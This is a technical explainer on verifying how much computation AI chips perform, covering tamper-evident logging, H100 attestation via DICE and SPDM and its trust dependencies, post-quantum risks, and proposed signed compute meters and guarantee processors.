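A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the verifier saved the root when the log had six records. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator now supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The verifier uses the first two to rebuild the old root and all three to rebuild the new one. If both match, the first six records are the same in both versions, and the verifier can check this without seeing any of them.

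Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to either proof. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies public logs of the certificates that websites use, states that a consistency proof for n records contains at most log₂ n, rounded up, plus one hashes. It also puts one marker byte in front of records and a different one in front of internal nodes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off an internal node as a record.

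Crosby and Wallach also let each node of the tree carry a summary of everything below it, protected by the same hashes. In one of their examples, a bank's log keeps the largest transaction under each node. An inspector adding up computation could ask for the sum of N instead, and the root would then carry the total for the whole data centre. If an operator understated the total, the addition would be wrong at some node. Any inclusion proof passing through that node would reveal the error, and the operator couldn't predict which records the inspector would check.

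### A day of records from 100,000 chips

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and each signs one record a minute. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the chips produce

100,000 × 1,440 = 144 million records a day.

A common type of signature based on 384-bit elliptic curves takes 96 bytes, so the signatures add up to about 13.8 gigabytes a day, or 5 terabytes a year. One large hard disk could hold several years of them. The records arrive at about 1,670 a second. The prototype that Crosby and Wallach tested in 2009 could already log 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if other equipment made the signatures.

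One tree for the day's 144 million records would have 28 levels above the records, since 144 million is between 2²⁷ and 2²⁸. Proving that a particular record is in the tree takes at most 28 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 896 bytes. In a single hash chain of the same length, an average proof would need 72 million hashes, or about 2.3 gigabytes.

Small proofs make spot checks practical. An inspector who has a list of the chips can pick a chip and a minute at random and ask for that record. If 0.1% of the records are missing, the chance that 3,000 such requests will hit at least one gap is

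1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%,

and the proofs add up to less than 3 megabytes. Chips that the operator never declared won't be on the list, and finding those requires measurements made outside the chip.

With volumes this low, an export regulator could collect and check every record. The tree is more useful when the operator has reasons to keep most of the records private, as a state under inspection might. The operator could hand over one 32-byte root each day and later reveal only the records that the inspectors select. Each record would need to include a secret random number, because otherwise an inspector could hash every plausible value of N until one matched.

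The chips could also sign less often. If each chip kept its own chain and signed only the head of that chain once an hour, the signatures would take up only 230 megabytes a day. But records added since the last signature would be unprotected, and someone who disrupted the chip at the right moment could cause the loss of up to an hour of records.

### Keys that change over time

All these methods depend on keeping the signing key secret. An attacker who gets the key at 14:20 can sign a new version of the morning's records as well as false ones for the afternoon, and only readers who kept the old heads will notice. Forward security reduces the damage by regularly changing the key in a way that nobody can reverse. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik (2009) credit Bellare and Yee, who published the technical report *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* in 1997, with first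 defining the idea for logs.

Bellare and Yee divided time into periods, each with its own MAC key. The logging machine numbered the entries in a period and added a check value to each. At the end of the period, it wrote a closing entry stating the number of entries, then moved on to the next key. An attacker who broke in could rewrite entries from the current period but not from earlier ones.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, shortened the period to a single entry and added a hash chain. The logging machine begins by sharing a secret key A₀ with a trusted machine somewhere else. Leaving out the encryption they also used, it then handles each new record as follows:

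1. Extend the chain: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ).
2. Calculate a check value for the new head: zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ).
3. Calculate the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and erase Aᵢ.

An attacker who breaks in after record 500 finds A₅₀₁. Computing A₅₀₀ from it would require reversing the hash function, so the attacker can't make a valid check value for a false record 500 or any earlier record. The trusted machine still has A₀ and can compute every key. To check one entry, it has to compute all the keys before it, which *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) calls a practical weakness. The work is negligible for a chip with 1,440 records a day.

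Schneier and Kelsey described the limits of their method. Once an attacker controls the machine, the attacker can make it log anything. Cryptography can reveal that entries have been deleted but can't prevent the deletion. The scheme is also unnecessary if the machine has a reliable connection to a trusted one, because it can send each entry there as it is made.

The method also relies on the machine erasing its old keys. A hypervisor that saved a copy of a virtual machine at 09:00 still has the 09:00 key and can calculate all the later ones from it. An operator who controlled the host from the start may also have A₀. Forward security in host software therefore helps an operator against intruders but does little for a regulator who suspects the operator. It would be more useful inside the chip, where a laboratory that extracted the key in June still could not rewrite the records for May.

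As with other MACs, whoever holds A₀ can also forge the entire log. Ma and Tsudik built versions with signatures, in which the private key keeps changing but one public key can be used to check every entry. On a 1.73 GHz laptop, the fastest of the three they tested took 5.6 milliseconds to sign an entry and update the key, and 21 seconds to check 10,000 entries. Checking 144 million records would take about 85 hours, so a verifier would need four such laptops to keep up with the data centre. The slowest version took more than 15 times as long to check the same log.

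### Cutting off the end of a log

Someone who breaks into a machine usually wants to remove the latest log entries, because they record the break-in. Ma and Tsudik found that the earlier schemes allowed this, which is called a truncation attack. In Schneier and Kelsey's log, each entry has its own check value, so an attacker can delete the last ten entries of a 500-entry log and the remaining 490 will still pass every test. Schneier and Kelsey end each log with a closing entry that an attacker can't forge, but a log that is still open doesn't have one yet, so its absence doesn't reveal the deletion.

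Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to keep a single check value for the whole log. In their simplest version, the machine updates it with each record:

uᵢ = H(uᵢ₋₁, MAC(Aᵢ, recordᵢ))

It then erases uᵢ₋₁ and the individual MAC along with the old key. An attacker who breaks in after record 500 finds only u₅₀₀. To pass off the first 490 entries as the full log, they would need u₄₉₀, which no longer exists and can't be recalculated without the old keys.

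The disadvantage is that one damaged record makes the check fail for the whole log. The verifier can't tell which record is damaged or whether the cause was tampering or a bad disk. An operator who wanted to discredit the log could damage a record on purpose.

A simpler defence is to require records at fixed times. Ma and Tsudik considered this and thought it wasteful for ordinary computers, where events come in bursts, but readings from AI chips are regular anyway. If chip X must send one signed and numbered record a minute, a verifier with a clock knows at 15:00 that sixty should have arrived since 14:00. If any are missing, the operator has to say that the chip was off or broken, and the verifier must again decide how many such explanations to accept.

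Crashes make those explanations more believable. A computer that loses power often loses its most recent entries, so an attacker can delete entries and then crash the machine. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) reports that Blass and Noubir showed every secure logging system existing at the time was vulnerable to this. The 2019 paper also considers an attacker who can watch the log as it grows, as an operator could. It proves that, without further assumptions, a verifier that has only its secret key can't be secure against such an attacker. The verifier needs help from outside the machine, such as copies of recent heads.

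### Recent logging systems in tests

Most measurements of tamper-evident logs come from ordinary servers that record every request programs make to the operating system. These servers add log entries much more often than a chip that reports once a minute, so the measurements show how the logs perform under heavy load. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) compares its own system, Nitro, with several existing ones.

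Zhao and colleagues found that the truncation attack still worked on a recent system, KennyLoggings, which stores its check values unencrypted beside the log. An attacker can delete the latest entries and restore the check value from before they were added. In their formal game, the attacker gets the current key and all the stored check values, and wins if the auditor accepts a log that is shorter than the original or differs from it in any original entry. The attacker always wins against KennyLoggings. Nitro keeps one running check value and occasionally saves an encrypted copy. These copies let an auditor narrow down where the tampering happened, and the encryption prevents the attacker from using them to restore an old value. The attacker's chance of winning against Nitro is tiny if the standard functions it is built from are secure.

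The logging system QuickLog2 used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the programs it was monitoring. Under heavy load, the existing systems lost between 31% and 98% of their entries, even without an attacker. Nitro lost almost none, and performed 10 to 25 times better in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better on realistic work.

Losses on that scale undermine the log as evidence, even if the cryptography is sound. If a system drops an event before adding it to the check value, the log will still pass every test. If it drops the event afterwards, the log will appear to have been tampered with when nobody has done so. One record a minute shouldn't overload a chip, but a collector receiving records from 100,000 chips could fall behind, so the verifier would want to see it tested at full load.

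### Different logs for different readers

An operator can also keep two logs. Suppose it shows the regulator a tree in which chip X was idle between 14:00 and 15:00, and shows a customer a tree in which the chip was working on the customer's job. The operator can validly sign both roots and give both readers correct inclusion and consistency proofs. Neither reader can detect this split view alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log could do this, but their specification doesn't cover the remedy.

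The chips' own signatures limit how far the two versions can differ. If chip X signs numbered records and never reuses a number, the operator can't have two versions of record 43, so it can only leave different records out of each tree. If software on the host signs the records, the records' contents can differ too.

Readers can expose a split view by comparing roots. Two signed roots for the same number of records should be identical, and if they differ, the pair is proof of dishonesty that anyone can check. If one log is longer, readers can ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two, which it won't be able to produce. Crosby and Wallach therefore want everyone who receives a signed root to pass it promptly to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. They also stress that an operator can tamper freely with the records under a root it knows nobody will ever check.

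Alternatively, the operator can publish its roots somewhere it can't edit. Crosby and Wallach mention newspapers, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, uses a blockchain. The paper contrasts this with Amazon's CloudTrail service, which protects cloud customers' logs but requires them to trust Amazon, and so is little help in a dispute with Amazon. A published root also shows that the records under it existed by the date of publication, even if someone later breaks the signature scheme.

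Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines could record each other's chain heads in their own logs, so that anyone rewriting one log would have to rewrite the others too. This would add little protection within one data centre, where the same operator controls all the machines, but it could work between rival companies.

The logs behind some internet services now use witnesses, which are independent servers that store the last root they saw from a log and require a consistency proof before signing the next one. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, readers can refuse any root that lacks signatures from a minimum number of witnesses. With five witnesses and a minimum of four, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness won't do that, so the operator would have to corrupt three of the five. This works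 only if all readers rely on the same group of witnesses. If the regulator and the customer trust separate groups, the operator can show each group a different log. Witnesses receive only hashes, which might make them acceptable to a state that doesn't want outsiders reading its records.

The log itself can also run inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM), so that the operator can't tamper with it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't prevent split views by itself. An operator could run two copies of the approved logging software, both of which would pass attestation, and write records to one while showing readers the other. In the paper's system, each log creates its own key pair inside the CVM, and the AI service that writes the records is tied to that particular public key, which users check before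 they send any data. In a test with an H100, recording every disclosure of a user's data before it happened added 0.44% to the time an AI agent took to finish its tasks. Users of this system don't need witnesses, but they have to trust the processor manufacturers.

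## Published chip designs: how a hardware key signs an attestation report

Every signed log needs a private key that the operator can't access, and NVIDIA's recent GPUs already contain one. The H100 uses this key, which is burned into its silicon, to sign attestation reports about its identity, firmware and settings. The design draws on standards that other chip makers also use.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

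If any firmware on a chip could use the same signing key, malicious firmware could sign a statement that it was the genuine version. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, prevents this by making the key depend on the firmware. When the chip starts, boot code that nobody can change hashes the first piece of changeable firmware and mixes the result with the chip's secret, s:

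c₁ = HMAC(s, H(firmware₁))

HMAC is a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function. The boot code then blocks access to s until the next restart. The first firmware does the same for the firmware it loads:

c₂ = HMAC(c₁, H(firmware₂))

The chip generates its signing keys from these values. If somebody changes one byte of the first firmware, c₁ and everything derived from it change. The altered firmware can't calculate the old keys because it never has access to s.

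The verifier also has to know which firmware a key belongs to, so the certificates include firmware hashes. In NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card, one certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the next contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The key certified by the latter signs the card's reports, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

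DICE also helps a chip recover from a firmware flaw. An attacker might use a bug in firmware version 1 to steal the chip's signing key, but once the owner installs version 2, the chip derives a new key that the attacker doesn't have. The stolen key still works, so the verifier must stop accepting version 1.

An ordinary update also changes the key, which is a disadvantage for logs. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data centre hardware designs, calls it "certificate deactivation" when a change in a device's inputs gives it a new identity key. A verifier following chip X through an update therefore needs a longer-lasting key that links the old signing key to the new one.

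### From the fused secret to a signed report

The H100 has such a key, the Device Identity Key, which doesn't change with the firmware. NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the chip uses it, but the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues gives roughly this sequence:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns the Device Identity Key into fuses in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
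2. At start-up, fixed boot code checks NVIDIA's signature on the first firmware, which checks the next, and so on. Some boards have a separate security chip that also checks the first firmware.
3. The GPU mixes its fused secret with hashes of particular firmware to derive an Attestation Key. It signs a certificate for this key with the Device Identity Key.
4. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its two keys, and the driver supplies those for the authority that certified the chip, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a corrupt driver could supply a false one.
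5. The verifier asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
6. The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a report signed with the Attestation Key. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of some firmware or setting, and a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions.
7. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected hashes for those versions, called reference values, and compares them with the report.
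8. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

In this arrangement, the verifier is a program inside the customer's confidential virtual machine (CVM). A remote customer must also check that it is connected to the right CVM. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation of H100 servers in Google's cloud by the security company CENSUS, linked two reports to do this. The Intel processor signed a report containing the customer's nonce and a hash of the CVM's network certificate. The customer then used that certificate to connect securely to the CVM and asked for the GPU's report. The CVM chose the nonce for the GPU, so the customer had to trust the CVM's software to request a new report and not reuse an old one.

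### What a valid report covers

Intel (2026) has published a sample result from its attestation service, which passes GPU reports to NVIDIA for checking. For each GPU, the sample gives the hardware model, a unique identifier, and the versions of the driver and start-up firmware. It also records that debugging was off, the nonce matched, the signature was valid, the hashes matched their reference values and the certificates were still valid. It does not include utilisation, power or the number of operations.

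Some of these entries cover less than they appear to. The sample gives the driver version as 590.48.01, but CENSUS found that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads into it, not the driver itself. A malicious driver could load genuine firmware and then interfere with the encrypted link. The verifier can rule this out only if the processor's attestation covers the driver. The GPU also hashes only selected important settings, because much of what is in its memory and registers changes too often to have an expected value.

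The report also describes the GPU at a single moment. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the hardware prevents changes to the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. A good report at 14:00 should therefore remain accurate until the GPU resets, unless someone exploits a bug in the running firmware. But even if reports at 14:00 and 15:00 are both good, the operator could have reset the GPU in between, loaded an older firmware version, and then restored the approved one. A trusted CVM that kept its encrypted session with the GPU open for the whole hour would detect the reset, because a reset destroys the session's keys.

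Suppose chip X performs 9.1 × 10¹⁷ operations between 14:00 and 15:00. The operator requests a fresh attestation report with the regulator's nonce and sends it to the regulator with a note that N, the number of operations, was 9.1 × 10¹⁵. The report passes every check because the signature covers the nonce and the hashes but not N, which came from software on the host. The regulator has learned that somebody could get an answer from chip X and that the chip was running approved firmware, but nothing reliable about how much work the chip did.

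The operator could hash N together with the regulator's nonce and give the result to the GPU as the nonce to sign. The signature would prevent anyone from changing N afterwards, but it would not show that N was true, because the GPU signs whatever nonce it receives. Authenticating N would require firmware covered by the report to read the counters and sign the result itself, as in proposals for signed activity records.

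Confidential mode also leaves the regulator with less data to compare N against. It disables the performance counters and restricts the management controller to anonymous information about the card's health, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

### The SPDM exchange

The messages between the GPU and its driver follow SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from DMTF, an industry body whose members include AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. One side, the requester, sends requests, and the other, the responder, answers them. They first agree on a protocol version, the features they both support and the algorithms they will use. The requester can then fetch certificates, send a challenge, request signed measurements or open an encrypted session. SPDM signatures cover a transcript of earlier messages, so if an attacker has altered the opening negotiation to force a weaker algorithm, signature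 verification fails.

Some of the standard's many options weaken the result. For example, a requester can ask for measurements before authenticating the device. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) explains that the specification discourages this order because the request clears the transcript that the later challenge relies on.

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* documents another risky option. In the switches that connect GPUs in its GB200 racks, small security chips sign hashes of the firmware beside them, and the management controller collects the signed hashes. The controller can't alter them without invalidating the signatures. But in one of the two interfaces for requesting them, the nonce is optional. If the verifier doesn't send one, the controller makes one up, and the verifier has no proof that the signed hashes are new.

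### Formal analyses of SPDM

In *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023), Cremers, Dax and Naska made the first detailed mathematical models of the protocol. They used Tamarin, a program that tries either to prove that a protocol has a given security property against a given attacker or to find an attack. Their attacker can read, block and alter any message on the network, and send made-up ones. SPDM was too large to model as a whole, so they split it into four models and proved the main security properties of each.

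Their next paper, *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024), combined the parts into one model with 71 rules. They expected the combination to be secure, but Tamarin found an attack. SPDM devices can set up a session with certificates or with a secret key that both sides received in advance, and the attack switches from one method to the other:

1. The attacker starts a session with a device using the certificate method. The attacker doesn't have to prove who they are at this stage, and both sides calculate the same temporary keys.
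2. The attacker sends the closing message from the shared-key method, protected with those temporary keys.
3. The device checks the message, finds that the keys match, and concludes that the attacker knows the secret shared key.

The attack makes the device treat an impostor as a trusted partner. Cremers and colleagues carried it out on DMTF's reference software, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. DMTF changed both the software and the standard so that a session must finish with the method it started with.

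The flaw probably didn't expose the H100's attestation. According to the vulnerability record *CVE-2023-31127* (2023), it affected only devices that supported both methods with mutual authentication, and CENSUS found that NVIDIA's GPU driver doesn't use pre-shared keys. The attack also bypassed the device's check on who was sending requests, but didn't let anyone forge the device's responses.

For the repaired protocol, Cremers and colleagues proved that the responder is who it claims to be, that both sides authenticate each other under every method, that session keys stay secret, and that measurements arrive unaltered. The last property matters most for attestation. Simplified, it is

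Receive(pk, d) at time i ⇒ Send(sk, d) at some time t < i,

where sk is the private key that matches pk. If a requester accepts data d from the device with public key pk, then the device with the matching private key really did send d earlier. The proof is silent on whether d is true, so firmware that reported a false N over SPDM would satisfy the property.

The model also treats the cryptographic algorithms as perfect. SPDM lets manufacturers define their own requests, and Cremers and colleagues warn that a badly designed one could undo most of the guarantees. If NVIDIA added a request for signed activity records this way, the extended protocol would need a new analysis.

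Other proofs concern the code. AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) describes how the two companies implemented part of SPDM 1.1 for NVIDIA's device firmware in SPARK, a programming language with tools that can prove the absence of certain errors, such as reading past the end of a message. Such proofs remove a common source of security flaws, but they wouldn't have prevented the attack found with Tamarin, because the standard itself allowed the switch.

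### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Outsiders can't read the boot code or most of the firmware in NVIDIA's GPUs, so they can't repeat this kind of analysis for the whole chip. But anyone can read the circuit design, boot code and firmware of Caliptra, a hardware root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched together in 2022. Chip designers can build Caliptra into a larger chip.

Caliptra derives its keys using the DICE scheme and keeps them in storage that the firmware can use for signing but can't read. A firmware bug might therefore let an attacker sign false statements for a while, but it shouldn't let them copy the key and sign elsewhere. The chip's owner can also add its own random values, which Caliptra uses to derive a second identity. Someone who copied the secret at the factory couldn't calculate the second identity's key.

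A public design lets rival states examine the same circuits for flaws. But it doesn't prove that a particular chip contains an unmodified copy, and the chip's maker still installs the first secret and arranges the first certificate.

### Who controls the root certificate

NVIDIA describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic, unmodified and working as intended. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it lets data centre owners check that hardware vendors "did the right thing", which they previously had to assume. This argument is convincing for tampering after the chip leaves the factory, because a thief, a dishonest reseller or a cloud company's employee would have to extract a key or find a flaw to pass off a counterfeit H100 or install altered firmware undetected.

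Attestation can't check NVIDIA itself, because NVIDIA writes the firmware, publishes the expected hashes, issues the certificates and decides which ones to revoke. According to its documentation for the security chip in one of its switches, NVIDIA keeps the root certificate authority, a second authority at its headquarters comes below it, and further authorities at the factories certify the devices.

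A customer or state that distrusts NVIDIA must therefore trust that nobody kept a copy of a chip's private key during manufacture. It must also trust that every certificate belongs to a real chip, since NVIDIA could generate a key on an ordinary computer and certify it as a GPU's. Finally, it must trust that the firmware behind each approved hash does only what NVIDIA describes.

Anyone using the chip already trusts NVIDIA's silicon, but NVIDIA's control of the root adds a further risk. The company could issue a false certificate at any time, perhaps under orders from a government, and no chip would show any trace of it. To cheat through the silicon instead, NVIDIA would have to build in a hidden circuit before it sold the chip, and a laboratory might find the circuit by taking a sample apart.

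A treaty body could deal with false certificates by keeping its own list of the chips' public identity keys. Inspectors could record each key when the operator installs the chip, and afterwards accept only reports that trace back to a listed key. NVIDIA (2026) doesn't support third-party attestation certificates on the external security chips in its systems, but inspectors can keep a list without storing anything on the device. The list wouldn't help if somebody had copied a private key, and it wouldn't show what the firmware does.

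To check the firmware, inspectors would need the source code and a way to confirm that it produces the approved hash. CENSUS tried a similar check on the software in Google's CVMs, and could calculate some of the expected hashes in advance from a public copy of the operating system. Google provides a tool for checking the hash of the firmware that starts the CVM, but doesn't publish that firmware's source code, so a matching hash shows only that the firmware is the one Google approved.

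CENSUS concluded that attestation on the whole worked as intended. Its most serious finding about trust was that Intel can derive the private keys that certify its processors' attestation keys. Intel could therefore alter a processor's report and sign it again, and the certificates would still pass, though CENSUS thought this unlikely. The finding matters for GPUs because a customer using one in a CVM also relies on the processor's report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable states, lists this dependence as a weakness. It calls for accelerators that can isolate their own memory and verify their own code without the processor's help, and warns that such features take years to develop.

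Checking reports also means continuing to depend on NVIDIA. Intel's service can run its GPU verifier locally, but the verifier still gets the expected hashes and revocation status from NVIDIA. For isolated sites, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that stores this information on the premises, under an agreement with NVIDIA. A site that rarely updates the information might miss a revocation.

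If NVIDIA revokes a certificate in the GPU's chain, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the customer stop using the device or software and get a replacement. Revocation is useful when somebody has stolen a key, but it also lets NVIDIA, or a government with power over it, make a customer's working chips fail attestation. Each online revocation check identifies the certificate, so it could reveal to NVIDIA which chips someone is checking and when.

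The response to a revocation check must be recent, or an operator could replay one from before the revocation. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes a test that the response contains the right nonce, but the sample query in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* omits the nonce.

More equipment will have these dependencies as attestation spreads. An NVIDIA talk in June at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) covered plans to attest the dozens of GPUs, processors and switches in a Vera Rubin rack as one system.

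A US export regulator may be fairly comfortable with NVIDIA, a US company, holding the root, although NVIDIA earns its money from the operators being inspected. A rival state would have much more reason to object.

### When elliptic-curve signatures become unsafe

NVIDIA's device keys use elliptic-curve signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could break. An attacker with such a computer could calculate chip X's private key from the public key in its certificate, without physical access to the chip. The same attack on NVIDIA's root key would let the attacker certify any number of GPUs that don't exist. If used on the keys for NVIDIA's reference values, it would let the attacker approve any firmware.

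Certificates normally expire, which forces their owners to replace old keys. In Intel's sample result, the certificates for the reference values expire in 2027, but the GPU's certificate chain does not expire until 31 December 9999. Somebody would therefore have to decide to stop trusting the GPU's keys, and replacing them is difficult because some parts of the scheme are fixed in the silicon.

| Part of the scheme | Would a quantum computer break it? | Can NVIDIA change it after sale? |
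|---|---|---|
| Fused secret used to derive other keys | No, if it is long enough | No |
| Device Identity Key | Yes | No |
| Boot code's check on firmware signatures | Yes, if it uses elliptic curves or RSA | No |
| Attestation Key | Yes | Only if the chip can run a new algorithm |
| NVIDIA's root and reference-value signatures | Yes | Yes, if verifiers install the new root |
| Hashes of firmware and records | No, at the lengths in use | Partly, through firmware |

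New firmware could in principle derive a post-quantum key from the fused secret, and the old identity key could sign a certificate for the new key. This would have to happen before anyone could break elliptic-curve cryptography, because afterwards an attacker could forge such a certificate. An inspector could also record the new public keys on site. With either method, the boot code would still accept firmware with a forged signature.

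The main replacement is ML-DSA, a signature standard that the US standards agency NIST published in 2024. It relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US National Security Agency has chosen the strongest version, ML-DSA-87, for national security systems. Its signatures are 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve signatures in NVIDIA's switches, and its public keys are 2,592 bytes. The keys and signatures in a chain of five certificates would take up

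5 × (2,592 + 4,627) ≈ 36,000 bytes,

up from about 1,000. That is no trouble for a server, though it could be for a small security chip with little memory.

Logs would grow more noticeably. If 100,000 chips each signed one record a minute, the signatures would come to

144 million × 4,627 bytes ≈ 666 gigabytes a day,

or about 243 terabytes a year. Signing the head of each chip's hash chain once an hour would reduce this to 11 gigabytes a day, slightly less than elliptic-curve signatures on every record would need.

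The protocol and some of the hardware are ready for post-quantum signatures. SPDM 1.4 supports post-quantum algorithms, and suppliers are advertising products for it, as the cryptography company PQShield does in *Post-quantum security in platform management*. But NVIDIA's documentation for the GB200 switches specifies SPDM 1.1, and a newer protocol doesn't help a chip that can't calculate the new signatures. Version 2 of Caliptra has circuits for ML-DSA-87 and gives each chip both an elliptic-curve identity and a post-quantum one.

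No public attack breaks ML-DSA. In a draft timetable from 2024, NIST proposed allowing elliptic-curve signatures until 2035.

For chips that may stay in service for many years, signing with both kinds of key and requiring both signatures to pass is probably safest. An attacker would then have to break both algorithms, and the extra elliptic-curve signature would add only 96 bytes. Buyers need to ask for this before the designers finish the chip, because an H100 already in a data centre will keep its elliptic-curve identity for as long as it runs.

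## Design proposals: signing records of what the chip computed

The H100's attestation report doesn't include how much work the chip did. Researchers have proposed several ways to produce a signed record of that work. The proposals differ in which component measures the work, which component signs the measurement, and how much information the record contains.

### Signed compute meters

The simplest proposal adds a secure meter to the chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that it could count arithmetic operations or instructions, or measure the volume of data moved. Unlike with today's performance counters, users could not tamper with it.

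Before taking any readings, the chip creates its own key pair, ideally in a small, separate security module, and the public key goes into a registry. The chip then reads the meter inside a protected area and signs the result. For chip X, the signed record might contain:

- the chip's identity and a hash of its firmware
- the verifier's nonce
- the lifetime total at 14:00, which is 9.1000 × 10²⁰ operations
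- the lifetime total at 15:00, which is 9.1091 × 10²⁰ operations

The verifier checks the signature, the firmware and the nonce, then subtracts one total from the other to get N = 9.1 × 10¹⁷.

Lifetime totals make it harder to hide work by withholding records. If the operator drops the record for this hour, the total at 16:00 still includes the missing operations. This works only if the total survives a loss of power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow to update after every operation and wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy to save it once more if the power fails. The chip also needs a clock the host can't set. Otherwise, the verifier has to date the totals by sending nonces at 14:00 and 15:00.

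A meter doesn't show what the operations were for. An inspector could add up the totals for a whole data centre but couldn't tell whether 10²⁵ operations went into one model or a thousand small jobs.

### Workload certificates

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes signed certificates that link computation to particular jobs. They depend on approved system software, meaning the firmware and operating system, running on both the AI chips and the ordinary processors. The process has five steps:

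1. The operator loads a job and declares, in a fixed format, whether it is training or inference (running a finished model). It also declares which memory locations or network packets hold the data and the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the data moving through the machine.
3. The software signs a certificate with a key held in hardware. The certificate might state that particular code and data produced a particular model.
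4. The software increases a count of certificates in storage that the operator can't edit.
5. The verifier sends a nonce, receives a signed copy of the count, and compares it with the number of certificates the operator has handed over.

Each certificate can also state how many GPU-hours the job used. Chip X's certificates for 14:00 to 15:00 should add up to one GPU-hour if the chip was busy throughout. If they add up to 0.7, the operator has to explain the other 18 minutes.

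Checking the declaration is the hardest step. During training, chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, and the software could look for this pattern. But an operator could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as harmless output, so the software has to examine what happens inside the cluster as well as what leaves it. The paper lists this as an unsolved problem.

The approved software must also run the whole time, because an operator could otherwise swap it out between checks, as with attestation. One remedy is a firmware update that permanently removes the option to switch off the start-up checks. Another is a counter that increases with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. The operator might also add a few chips without the software to a cluster and pass data through them unrecorded. To prevent this, each chip could require proof that its neighbours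 run the software before exchanging data with them.

### A separate guarantee processor

Both proposals rely on the security of the AI chip itself, which is complex, secret and designed mainly for speed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes moving the measuring and signing to a small additional chip, the guarantee processor, in a sealed enclosure with the accelerator. Its design could be public, like Caliptra's. A machine could also contain three guarantee processors, each from a different manufacturer, and use the majority result when they disagree.

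In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through a component that the guarantee processor can read. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for this component, because other companies can already supply replacements for NVIDIA's card. However, a network card handles traffic between servers, not the faster NVLink traffic between neighbouring GPUs. The guarantee processor could also read the GPU's memory over the PCIe link, though a sophisticated operator might falsify the data the processor receives. As of April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential mode blocked other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory this way.

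A log can consist of memory snapshots. At random moments between 14:00 and 15:00, the guarantee processor hashes the contents of chip X's memory and stores the hashes. If an inspector later asks about that hour, the operator has to produce memory contents that match the hashes, plus the code and data that lead from one snapshot to the next. The idea comes from Yonadav Shavit, who proposed in 2023 that developers save snapshots of a model's weights during training so that inspectors could check them. Snapshots reveal a lot about a model, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that the operator could keep them and hand them over only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder.

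A more detailed log would list every operation and data transfer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would produce about 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator. Chip X's log for the hour would be 36 megabytes, and 100,000 chips would produce about 86 terabytes a day, more than 6,000 times as much data as one elliptic-curve signature per chip per minute. The processors would therefore have to summarise the log as they went along.

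A count of the operations behind a model is easy to summarise:

1. Each guarantee processor keeps a table with one row per accelerator, starting with its own.
2. When an accelerator sends data to another, the guarantee processor attaches its whole table.
3. The receiving processor adds any new rows to its own table and, where both tables have a row, keeps the higher number.
4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a signed copy of the table goes with it.

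Separate rows for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip X does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip Y, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, chip X would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The table lists 2,000 for X and 1,000 for Y, which gives the correct total of 3,000. With 100,000 chips, the table would be about 3 megabytes.

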